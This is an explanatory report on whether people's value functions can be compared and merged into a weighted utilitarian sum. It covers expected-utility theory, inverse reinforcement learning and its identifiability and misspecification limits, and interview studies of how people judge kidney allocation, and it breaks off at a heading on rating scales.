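# Whether human value functions agree across people and contexts, and whether they can be merged into one utilitarian goal

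## What it means for value functions to agree or to be merged

A value function gives each possible outcome a number for how much a person values it. Economists and decision theorists use these functions to describe what people want, and utilitarian philosophers hope to add them up to find the outcome that is best for everyone together. People who train AI models rely on them too. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from what the person does, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), both methods assume that a single reward or utility function models human preferences well.

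In the 1930s and 1940s economists rebuilt their theory on preferences alone and thought they had got rid of utility, and with it the link to classical utilitarianism. Almost at once, as *Expected utility* (2002) recounts, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern brought numerical utility back in their analysis of choice under uncertainty. The economist John Harsanyi then returned to adding up people's utilities in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He opens by admitting that the naïve version, in which anyone can measure and compare utilities by intuition, had not survived the criticism of the Pareto school. The utility numbers mean rather less than they seem to, and whether a better version exists depends on what they do mean.

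### Preference orderings and ordinal numbers

Decision theory starts from a relation between options. Write A ≾ B when a person finds B at least as good as A. If A ≾ B holds and B ≾ A does not, the person strictly prefers B; if both hold, the person is indifferent. The relation is an ordering when it satisfies two axioms:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≾ B or B ≾ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≾ B and B ≾ C, then A ≾ C.

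Both axioms can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) discusses whether anyone should have to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. The answer depends on what a preference is. If it is only a disposition to choose, completeness holds because a person who must choose will choose something. But if it is a judgment that one thing is better than another, completeness can fail because a person may not have made that judgment.

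The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, they will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to get A back. Each trade fits their preferences, but they end up with A again and less money.

When a finite set of options satisfies both axioms, there is a function u such that u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when A ≾ B. A value function that represents preferences in this way is a utility function. So far its numbers are *ordinal*, meaning that only their order matters, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 900 describe the same person equally well. This makes their averages meaningless. For example, if one pair of options has ordinal utilities 2 and 4 and another has 0 and 5, the averages are 3 and 2.5, and the first pair looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of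 the options unchanged, but it raises the second average to 5, so the second pair now looks better.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Preferences between lotteries show how far apart options are in value, which a ranking alone cannot. Suppose Ann prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. She can choose Bangkok for certain or a lottery that gives her either Cardiff or Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between the two when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam (0) to Cardiff (1). These numbers are *cardinal*, meaning that they represent the relative size of the gaps between options as well as their order.

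The procedure presupposes that Ann values a lottery at its expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what her preferences must be like for this to hold. They need completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries, and two further axioms:

- Continuity: if A ≾ B ≾ C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A ≾ B, then mixing each of them with the same chance of the same third thing C leaves the order unchanged.

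Continuity implies that no outcome is so bad that a person would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its probability. Many people say they would accept no risk of death for $10, yet they cross the street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

The theorem holds in both directions, so a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This u is unique up to *positive affine transformation*, meaning that multiplying it by any positive number and adding any constant gives a function that represents the same preferences. Ann's utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 could be replaced by 1, 4 and 5, using 4u + 1. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Rescaling preserves the ratios of gaps (for Ann, the step from Amsterdam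 to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on either set of numbers) but not absolute sizes or zero points.

Such ratios correspond to choices a person would make. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi 2008) shows that a person gains more by moving from A to A′ than from B to B′ exactly when that person prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A. In Ann's case, this means that she prefers Bangkok for certain to a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam.

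People do not always choose as expected utility theory requires. Maurice Allais constructed the best-known counterexample in the early 1950s. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would rather have a 33% chance of $2,500 than a 34% chance of $2,400. With u($0) set at 0, the first choice requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function fits both. Decision theorists still argue over whether the mistake is in these choices or in the independence axiom, but anyone who wants to infer a utility function from behaviour has to account for the pattern.

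Even when the axioms hold, people disagree about what u measures. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers merely reflect attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance; Harsanyi disagreed. The theorem cannot settle this dispute, because someone who likes Bangkok only moderately and hates risk may make the same choices as someone who likes Bangkok a good deal and does not mind risk, and both then get the same u. Treating u as a measure of strength of desire or of welfare therefore requires a further assumption.

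The theorem certainly does not let us compare utilities between people. Even if Ben has exactly the same preferences as Ann, including those about the 3/4 lottery, Cardiff may be wonderful for her and only the least bad option for him. Their choices among holidays, or among lotteries over holidays, would not reveal this difference, because the scale of each person's function is a convention.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, "value function" has a different meaning: the expected total reward from a given state onwards. If a chess program gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, a position from which it wins nine games in ten has a value of 0.9. This value is a forecast that depends on how well the program plays. A value function in this report's sense corresponds to the *reward function*, which defines what counts as winning.

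### Three meanings of "compatible"

Asking whether two people's value functions are compatible conflates at least three questions. The question of *identity* is whether the functions are the same up to rescaling, so that one is a positive affine transformation of the other. The question of *compromise* is whether, if the functions differ, there is an outcome that both people find acceptable. The question of *merger* is whether there is a single coherent ranking that respects both functions.

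Suppose that Ann and Ben must travel together, and that Ben's order is the reverse of Ann's.

| Destination | Ann | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two value functions are as far from identical as they can be. Compromise requires a standard of acceptability, so suppose each person accepts any option at least as good as a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, which is worth 0.5 to each. Both then accept Bangkok. The value functions can also be merged. Ranking lotteries by the expected value of the sum of the two functions satisfies all four axioms and the *Pareto condition*, which requires the merged ranking to put A above B if everyone prefers A to B.

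Now lower Bangkok to 0.3 for both of them. Neither ordering has changed, and yet no destination is acceptable to both any more. A merged ranking still exists. Bangkok's sum falls to 0.6, below the coin toss at 1, which is right by the Pareto condition, since both of them would now rather toss the coin. But the coin sends one of them to a place which that person likes least of all. A coherent merged function can exist, in other words, without removing any of the conflict. (It could not be otherwise: Ann's function taken alone is coherent and never violates the Pareto condition, and it ignores Ben entirely.)

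Merger can also fail where compromise is easy, if "respects both" means something more demanding. Suppose Ben now ranks Bangkok first, Amsterdam second and Cardiff last, while Ann still ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last. They could plausibly settle on Bangkok, which is his first choice and her second. But suppose we merge their orderings with an even-handed rule that follows them where they agree and declares a tie where they disagree. They agree only that Bangkok beats Amsterdam, so the rule ranks Bangkok above Amsterdam and ties Cardiff with both. This violates transitivity, which would require Bangkok and Amsterdam to tie as well. A more sophisticated rule could avoid this failure, but Arrow's theorem puts strict limits on every rule that uses only orderings.

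Of the three, only identity settles the other two. If two people share a function, the outcome they both like best is the natural one to agree on, and their shared ranking can serve as the merged one. This works only if the functions are defined over outcomes that name people instead of using "I" and "me". Two friends, Ann and Ben, who each want the last concert ticket may both say "I want the ticket", but Ann's function ranks "Ann gets the ticket" above "Ben gets the ticket", and Ben's ranks them the other way around.

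### The utilitarian goal

Utilitarians answer the question of merger with a particular formula:

W = Σ wᵢuᵢ

Here uᵢ is the value function of person i, wᵢ is the weight that person receives, and W is the merged function. A utilitarian goal system is any system, human or artificial, that picks the outcome with the highest W. Harsanyi's theorem, which derives the weighted sum from the Pareto condition and the axioms of expected utility, is the main reason to favor this form over its many rivals. To rank outcomes with the formula, we need the value functions, a common scale for them, and the weights.

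The functions come from observing people or asking them, and they must be cardinal. Harsanyi argued that ordinal functions are not enough for a utilitarian. If Ann's gains can be compared with Ben's, then two of Ann's own gains can be compared with each other by comparing each with Ben's, and a cardinal function requires only that.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not provide a common scale. If Ben's numbers in the table are multiplied by ten, they still represent the same preferences, but the sums become 1 for Cardiff, 8.25 for Bangkok and 10 for Amsterdam, so the plain sum now favours Amsterdam instead of Bangkok. Adding a hundred to all of Ben's numbers raises every sum equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. A utilitarian therefore needs common units but not a common zero, as Harsanyi noted, at least while the number of people stays fixed. Getting common units requires either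 an *interpersonal comparison* (a claim that one person gains or loses more than another from some change) or a *normalisation* (a rule that rescales each person's function so that the functions can be added).

The choice of weights affects the result as much as the choice of units. With the numbers in the table and weights that add up to 1, Bangkok has the highest W when Ann's weight is between 0.25 and 0.75. Cardiff has the highest W above that range, and Amsterdam does below it. Weights and units are interchangeable in the arithmetic, since counting Ben's function ten times has the same effect as measuring it in units a tenth the size. But a person could be sure how much Ben stands to gain, and so which unit to use, and still be undecided about how much weight his gain should get.

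### Choice, welfare and moral judgment

Each uᵢ could record at least three things: what a person chooses, what is good for them, or what they judge to be right. In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen complained that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, sum up his idea of what should be done and describe his actual choices. A person with no use for these distinctions, he wrote in the passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), "must be a bit of a fool". A smoker who buys another packet, knows it is bad for him and would vote for a ban on tobacco has a different ranking on each of the three measures.

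Philosophers mark part of this distinction with the phrase "good for". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* separates what is good for a particular person, meaning that person's welfare, from what is good without qualification. On one view, which Rawls seems to have attributed to utilitarians, what is good without qualification is the sum of what is good for each person. This is the formula for W with uᵢ as each person's welfare, and it doesn't justify using their choices or moral opinions as uᵢ instead.

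*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) asked survey respondents which of two hypothetical alternatives they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. The two answers usually matched. The differences were systematic, and predicted sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain choices beyond what predicted well-being explained. Choice is therefore a fair proxy for expected well-being, but its errors will not average out. Respondents were also predicting their well-being, which may differ from what they would experience.

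Adding value functions can distort the total if some represent welfare and others represent moral judgments. Let a be Ann's welfare and b be Ben's, on a common scale. Suppose Ann's function represents her own welfare, a, while Ben's represents his moral judgment, which gives them equal consideration: ½a + ½b. Adding the two functions with equal weights gives W = 1½a + ½b. Ann's welfare then counts three times as much as Ben's, only because Ben's function represents his impartial judgment instead of his own welfare.

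## Inferring a value function from behaviour

Choices are the easiest to observe of the three things a value function could record. Economists have long inferred preferences from what people buy, an approach called revealed preference. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies the same idea to sequences of actions. It searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning is given a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward.

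Engineers often use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to make a machine copy an expert, and any reward function that produces a good copy will do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with using IRL to find out what a person wants, where the inferred function has to match the person's real one. Comparing or adding people's value functions requires the second use, which is much harder.

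### From observed routes to a reward function

Suppose Ann drives to work each day and we want to know what she values in a route. An IRL model of her commute has six ingredients:

- States: the situations she can be in, here the stretches of road.
- Actions: what she can do in each state, here which road to turn into next.
- Transitions: the chance that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.
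- Trajectories: the recorded sequences of states and actions, here her drives.
- Features: measurable properties of each step, such as minutes, fuel and noise.
- A discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step she has to wait for it.

The reward for a step is often a weighted sum of the step's features, so the weights are the unknowns. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the chance of each action, in every state.

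We can't learn anything about Ann from this until we assume something about how she chooses. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem formally in 2000, assumed that the person's policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected total reward. Many reward functions meet this condition, even one that gives zero to everything, because every route is then equally good. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the first algorithms picked the function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but Ann's actual preference for her route may be weaker. She also takes the noisy main road on some days, which an optimal commuter would do only if she were indifferent between the routes.

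The maximum-entropy method, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, has mostly replaced the margin rule. It allows Ann to take worse routes, only less often. On a road network where each turn leads to a definite place, the probability that she drives a trajectory τ is

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′))

where R(τ) is the total reward of the drive and the sum runs over all the drives she could have made. Among all the probability distributions that match her average features, this one is the most spread out (has maximum entropy), so it builds in as little as possible beyond the data.

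The algorithm fits the weights by trial and correction. Suppose two routes differ only in noise, Ann takes the quiet one on 73% of days, and w is the reward for quiet. When w is 0, the formula predicts the quiet route on 50% of days, which is too few, so the algorithm raises w. At 0.5 the prediction is 62%. At 1 it is 73%, and the algorithm stops. With many features, it adjusts all the weights at once, raising the weight of any feature that appears more often in the real drives than in the predicted ones.

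### Strength of preference and consistency of choice

The value of 1 for quiet depends on an assumption hidden in the formula. For a choice between two options whose values differ by Δu, the general version is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔu))

where P is the chance of choosing the better option and β measures how consistently the person chooses it. At β = 0 the person tosses a coin, and as β grows the person almost never takes the worse option. RLHF uses the same formula for pairwise comparisons, where it goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model. For longer sequences, IRL researchers replace u with the expected total reward of taking an action and acting optimally afterwards, and call the result *Boltzmann rationality*.

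If P is 0.73, then βΔu is about 1. So Δu is about 1 if β is 1, and about 0.5 if β is 2. Ann may like quiet a lot and choose rather carelessly, or like it half as much and choose more carefully. Watching her for another year would give a more precise estimate of the 73%, but still only of the product βΔu, not of β and Δu separately.

This matters little for Ann alone. Suppose she also prefers the quiet route to a hilly one, and takes it 88% of the time when choosing between the two. Then βΔu is about 2, and the second gap is twice the first whatever β is. A cardinal function contains only the ratios of gaps, so we can recover hers if she is equally consistent in both choices. If steep hills are easier to notice than noise, part of the difference between 73% and 88% may come from β.

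The same ambiguity is serious when we compare people. Suppose Ben takes the main road over the quiet one 88% of the time, and the city has to close one of the two. With β = 1 for both of them, Ben's gap is 2 and Ann's is 1, so the sum favours keeping the main road. If Ben is a more consistent chooser, with β = 4, his gap is only 0.5 and the sum favours the quiet route. We can't tell from their driving which β is right for Ben. An analyst who sets β to 1 for everyone for convenience makes an interpersonal comparison without defending it, and gives extra weight to people who choose more consistently.

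*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that when an algorithm assumes Boltzmann rationality but has the wrong β, the function it infers still ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, which is enough for a machine that serves one person.

### Different rewards with the same behaviour

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number changes no ranking, as with any utility function. Sequences of actions allow a stranger change, called *potential shaping*. Give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and set

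R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action that leads from state s to state s′. Let γ be 0.9, let the park on Ann's way have Φ = 5, and let every other place have 0. Driving into the park now earns an extra 4.5. Driving out of it costs 5, which is worth 4.5 at the start of the drive because it comes one step later. The two cancel. In general each state's Φ enters once with a plus and once with a minus, so every drive from the same starting point changes by the same amount. Under R₂ Ann loves entering the park and hates leaving it, and she takes exactly the routes she took before.

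When an action's outcome depends on chance, value can also be redistributed among the possible outcomes without changing the action's average value. Suppose Ann finds a seat on her bus half the time. A function that gives 4 for sitting and 0 for standing makes the bus worth 2 on average, and so does a function that gives 2 for either. Skalse and Abate prove that scaling, shaping and this kind of redistribution, in any combination, are the only changes that preserve the ranking of all policies.

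Shaping is mostly harmless in a merged function, because the shaping terms of several people add up to another shaping term, which cancels in the same way. But it cancels only at the discount rate for which it was made. At γ = 0.5, the park would be worth 4.5 − 2.5 = 2 more than before, and an impatient driver with this reward function would make a detour to visit it. Similarly, if the city adds buses and the chance of a seat rises to 90%, the bus is worth 3.6 under the first bus function but still 2 under the second. An inferred function can therefore be perfect in the setting where the person was observed and wrong in the next one. According to Skalse and Abate, no standard IRL model can rule this out when the transitions or the discount rate change.

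One way to narrow down what people value is to observe them in several environments. If Ann always takes the quiet route, observers can't tell whether she prefers the main road or the hilly one until the quiet route is closed. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining environments reduces the ambiguity when rewards depend only on the state and the action. The method is limited in practice because researchers can rearrange a simulated road network as often as they like, but can't do the same with a person's life.

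Another option is to observe several people. If Ann and a more patient colleague share a reward function, a shaping term that doesn't affect her behaviour will usually conflict with his. This is useful for learning a skill from several experts who have the same aim, but it can't show whether people's value functions agree, because it assumes they do.

### Separating values from irrationality

So far we have assumed that we know how Ann chooses, apart from β. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens when we have to learn this as well. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π when p(R) = π.

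Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is. If Ann always takes the quiet route, all of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well | Quiet is good | Ann likes quiet and gets it |
| Plans as badly as possible | Quiet is bad | Ann hates quiet and always ends up with it |
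| Produces Ann's actual policy regardless of reward | Zero everywhere | Ann wants nothing |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ann does, 0 for anything else | Ann never makes a mistake |

Observing the person in more environments doesn't help distinguish the four pairs, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and all four pairs predict that behaviour correctly.

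Scientists who face too many hypotheses usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They prove that the last two pairs in the table are among the simplest compatible ones, because a few lines of code turn π into either of them, and any compatible pair must contain enough information to reproduce π. They also prove that the true pair, whatever it is, is about as simple as its reversal (a planner that does the opposite, with a reward function of the opposite sign), because reversing both takes only a few symbols of code.

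The proofs assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Someone could design a language to favour the true pair, but that seems a weak way to avoid the result. The paper also argues for the conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. The true pair would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. Even without this conjecture, simplicity fails as a way to infer values, because it can't distinguish Ann's values from their exact opposite.

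The stakes are high if an AI system has to act on what it infers. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that if any reward function might be the true one, then whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

People nevertheless judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational that don't come from observation. IRL can use such assumptions too. For example, Boltzmann rationality is the assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which rules out the hypothesis that Ann hates quiet.

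The assumption partly determines which values an analyst infers, which is a good reason to state it openly. For example, no utility function fits the Allais choices. An analyst who thinks they are mistakes will correct for them, and one who thinks they express a reasonable taste for certainty will not, so the two will infer different values from the same behaviour. They can't settle the disagreement simply by asking the person. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 which choices were rational in Allais's problem, the answers differed, and some people changed theirs after hearing an argument for the other side.

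Evidence about how a person reasons might help identify what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who matches Bob's bet when she could have folded. She may want his money and expect to win, judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose, judging by his confident manner. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites. Knowing whether she attended to the cards or to Bob would show which explanation is right, but only to someone who already knew which of her mental processes were about cards.

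### When the model of the chooser is wrong

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes a simple planner instead of learning one, and people do not fit it. People discount the future hyperbolically (steeply at first and then more slowly) and care about risk, while most IRL models assume a constant discount rate and indifference to risk.

An error in the model of how a person chooses leads to an error in the values inferred from her choices. Suppose each minute of driving lowers Ann's utility by 0.1 and she doesn't mind noise. The main road takes 20 minutes and the quiet route takes 30, but she believes the reverse. She therefore expects the quiet route to be better by 1, and with β = 1 she takes it 73% of the time. An analyst who knows the true times and assumes that Ann does too will infer from this rate that the quiet route is better for her by 1 overall, even though the longer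 drive makes it worse by 1. The analyst will wrongly conclude that quiet is worth 2 to her, or 20 minutes of driving a day.

According to Skalse and Abate, how accurate the model must be depends on how much of the value function we need. If we only want to know which policies are best for the person, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes the best action more often than the others and takes every action sometimes. (Ann fails this test, since her best route is the main road.) If we want the ranking of all policies, the model can be wrong only about β. A model that assumes people choose optimally must be exactly right. Under nearly any natural model, if the discount rate or the transitions are wrong, we aren't guaranteed to learn even which policies are best.

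Merging value functions requires the more demanding standard. When Ann and Ben chose a holiday, the outcome depended on how much each of them liked Bangkok, which was neither's first choice. Most compromises are like this, so a method that finds only each person's favourite option leaves out the values needed to choose a compromise.

These theorems test only whether the inferred function is right, not how wrong it is. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measure the distance between reward functions, which is zero when two functions rank all policies the same way. They find that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred function.

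These results show only that wrong models can produce large errors, because they concern guarantees that must hold for every reward function a person might have. Restricting the set of possible functions may be safer. For instance, if only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount rate no longer changes which policies are best. In a 2021 study cited by Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues tried IRL with many models from behavioural psychology and found that wrong models did produce large errors, which shrank as the models improved. Researchers have built IRL methods for hyperbolic discounters and for people who care about risk. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step and met serious practical difficulties.

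### Reward and instrumental value

IRL also has trouble with things that people want for the sake of something else. In an example from de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. An IRL system may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when what she wants is not to have flu. De Font-Reaulx argues that this conflates reward, which is the value an outcome has for her in itself, with its total value, which includes what she expects it to lead to. He writes the total value of an outcome o as

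V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is the reward and Impact is the difference that o makes, by the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of each further outcome xᵢ. Say flu is worth −10 to Miriam and its absence 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. Expected value then rises from −3 to −1, so being vaccinated is worth 2 to her with a reward of zero. If next year's vaccine doesn't work, its value drops to zero. A system that had recorded the 2 as a reward would still send her to the clinic.

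The objection is right about a model that includes vaccination but leaves out flu. A model that includes both can in principle assign the reward to avoiding flu and calculate the vaccine's value by planning, as reinforcement learning normally does. But a single visit to the clinic fits both a reward for avoiding flu and a reward for vaccination itself. Telling them apart requires a situation in which a person can get the vaccine or the protection without the other, so the problem is partly another case of the ambiguity between reward functions that fit the same behaviour.

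De Font-Reaulx also concludes from the structure he describes that an AI system could infer a person's values from other values. This would help because people care about far more outcomes than they ever choose between. He is confident, for example, that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from what nearly everyone wants for their health, not from anything the cousin has done. An AI system could use the same kind of inference to estimate how people value outcomes that nobody has faced, which a merged function would also have to rank. The scorpion is an easy case, though, and the method only extends known values to new situations. Someone still has to find out what each person values for its own sake and what they believe.

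Two people can agree in their rewards but differ in their total values. If Ben stays at home because he thinks the vaccine is useless, he and Miriam differ about vaccination but may dread flu equally. A comparison based on choices alone would count their difference as a conflict of values.

### Learning separate values and then their weights

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, break the reward function into parts that have names. They start from a list of values such as efficiency and sustainability, and assume that everyone in a society means roughly the same by each. People then differ only in how much weight they give to each value:

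R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

where each Rᵢ scores how well a step serves one value. In their example, a short drive through a congested city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a slightly slower motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who weights efficiency twice as heavily gets −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, and so takes the motorway, although it is worse on the value that counts double.

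The method first learns each Rᵢ from pairs of trajectories, each pair labelled with a number between 0 and 1 for how much better one trajectory serves that value. This number comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, but it is a rating rather than a frequency of choice, so it does not depend on how consistently anyone chooses. The method then uses maximum-entropy IRL to find the weights that best explain a particular agent's behaviour.

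The method was tested on simulated agents in two environments. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible, whatever the danger). After training on 10,000 rated pairs for each value, the method recovered the weights of six agents to within about 0.002. It also predicted over 99% of their preferences between randomly chosen trajectories.

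The second environment is a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai, with agents who care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The first stage went almost perfectly. The second reproduced the agents' routes exactly, but not always their weights:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Inferred weights | Preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
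| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.41, 0.02, 0.57 | 98% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98% |

The agent in the first row gives no weight to sustainability, but the method infers that it gives some. This happens because fuel consumption and travel time rise and fall together on these roads, so a driver who wants to save time behaves much like one who wants to save fuel. If electric cars ended this correlation, the true and inferred weights could lead to different routes.

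These errors appeared under very favourable conditions. The simulated agents maximised a weighted sum, the ratings came from the true scores, and the weights were fitted to each agent's complete policy, whereas a real study would have only a sample of drives. The paper also acknowledges that people in a multicultural society may not mean the same thing by a value, in which case differences in meaning could be mistaken for differences in weight. With human subjects, the first-stage ratings would have to come from asking people, and the paper suggests having them score each trajectory on a numerical scale.

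## Inferring a value function from survey answers

Researchers can use surveys to ask people about choices they have never faced, such as which of two patients should get a donated kidney. They also ask people to rate how satisfied they are with their lives, or how important obeying the law is to them. Inferring a value function from these answers requires assumptions about how people answer, just as inverse reinforcement learning requires assumptions about how people act.

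### Paired comparisons

In a paired comparison, the researcher describes two options by their features and asks which one the person prefers. After enough questions, the researcher fits a weight for each feature. The value of any option is then the weighted sum of its features, even if nobody asked about that option. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula as for Ann's choice between two routes, with β set to 1. If option A exceeds option B by d₁ on one feature and by d₂ on another, the gap in value is

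Δu = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂

and the best weights are those that make the person's actual answers most probable.

Suppose we ask Ann which of two patients should get a kidney, and describe each patient only by the years of life they would gain and the years they have waited. In four questions, the patients have waited equally long, but one would gain ten more years of life. Ann picks that patient three times. In four more questions, one patient would gain ten more years and the other has waited five years longer. Ann picks each kind of patient twice.

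Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap in value of ln 3, or about 1.10, so each year of life gets a weight of 0.11. The even split means five years of waiting count for as much as ten years of life, so each year of waiting gets 0.22. Suppose that in a new pair, the first patient would gain four more years of life and the second has waited three years longer. The first patient's value minus the second's is 4 × 0.11 − 3 × 0.22 = −0.22, so we would expect Ann to pick the second patient about 55% of the time.

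Eight answers are far too few. If Ann had changed one of her first four answers, both weights would have fallen to zero or grown without limit, depending on which answer she changed. More answers would fix this, but the size of the weights would still depend on both how strongly she feels and how consistently she chooses.

The model is linear, and collecting more answers would not change that. It treats ten extra years of life as the same gain whether a patient goes from 5 to 15 or from 25 to 35, and it gives a year of waiting the same weight whatever else is true of the patient. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues recount in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) that many researchers have nevertheless fitted linear functions to people's moral judgments, including their views on kidney exchange and on transporting donated food.

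### How people decide about kidneys

To find out whether people reason in this way, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public online between January and July 2024. They asked each participant to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that sets the rules for allocating kidneys. Participants said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between the patients in each of three pairs and explained their choices. Six features described each patient: years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

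The interviewers built one pair for each participant from two features the participant had just called relevant, each favouring a different patient. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers between sessions. Participants disagreed on both of these pairs, with 14 choosing patient A in one and 12 in the other.

Some of the reasoning resembled a weighted sum. Four participants gave each patient points for favourable features. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, from following one's gut to adding up weights, many participants said adding up weights was closest to what they did. They could say which features mattered more, but not by how much.

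Half of the participants used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other way. One counted two dependents the same as one, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". A linear model would weight each dependent equally, giving the first too little weight and the second too much for this participant. Others took waiting time seriously only from about five years on, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. The importance of a feature could also depend on other features. Two participants thought that child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

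We could repair the model by adding a yes-or-no feature for having dependents, or a separate weight for the dependents of young patients. The result would still be a value function, though not a linear one. But the repairs would differ from person to person, and the researcher would need to know which each person's model needed.

Another participant's rule causes a deeper problem. This participant looked at years of life first, and at dependents only if the patients were close on years of life. Suppose that "close" means within three years, and consider three patients:

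| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 12 | 1 |
| Z | 14 | 0 |

Someone following the rule chooses X over Y and Y over Z, because in each pair the years gained are close and the choice depends on dependents. They choose Z over X, because Z would gain four more years than X. These choices violate transitivity, so no value function can represent them. A researcher who fitted the Bradley–Terry model to them would still get weights, but would mistake the cycle for careless answering.

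Some considerations were hard to express as the value of an outcome. Several participants wanted to hold past irresponsible conduct against a patient, and some thought it unfair to use features beyond a patient's control, such as obesity with a genetic cause. Philosophers have tried to include such considerations in utility functions, but Keswani and colleagues point out that this is difficult.

Four participants also changed their minds during the interview. One had said that working hours should not matter, but then began to use them as a sign of how good life would be after the transplant. Six were unsure of some of their judgments. These people were partly working out what they thought during the interview, so they may not have had a finished value function for a survey to find.

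Twenty interviews can show that these strategies exist, but not how common they are. People's explanations may also differ from their real reasons, and many participants confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. A weighted sum might still predict most choices well, but it is least likely to in hard cases, where features favor different choices. Keswani and colleagues cite studies in which fitted utility models performed poorly on those cases. A merged function has to handle them because their outcomes depend on the weights.

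### Rating scales

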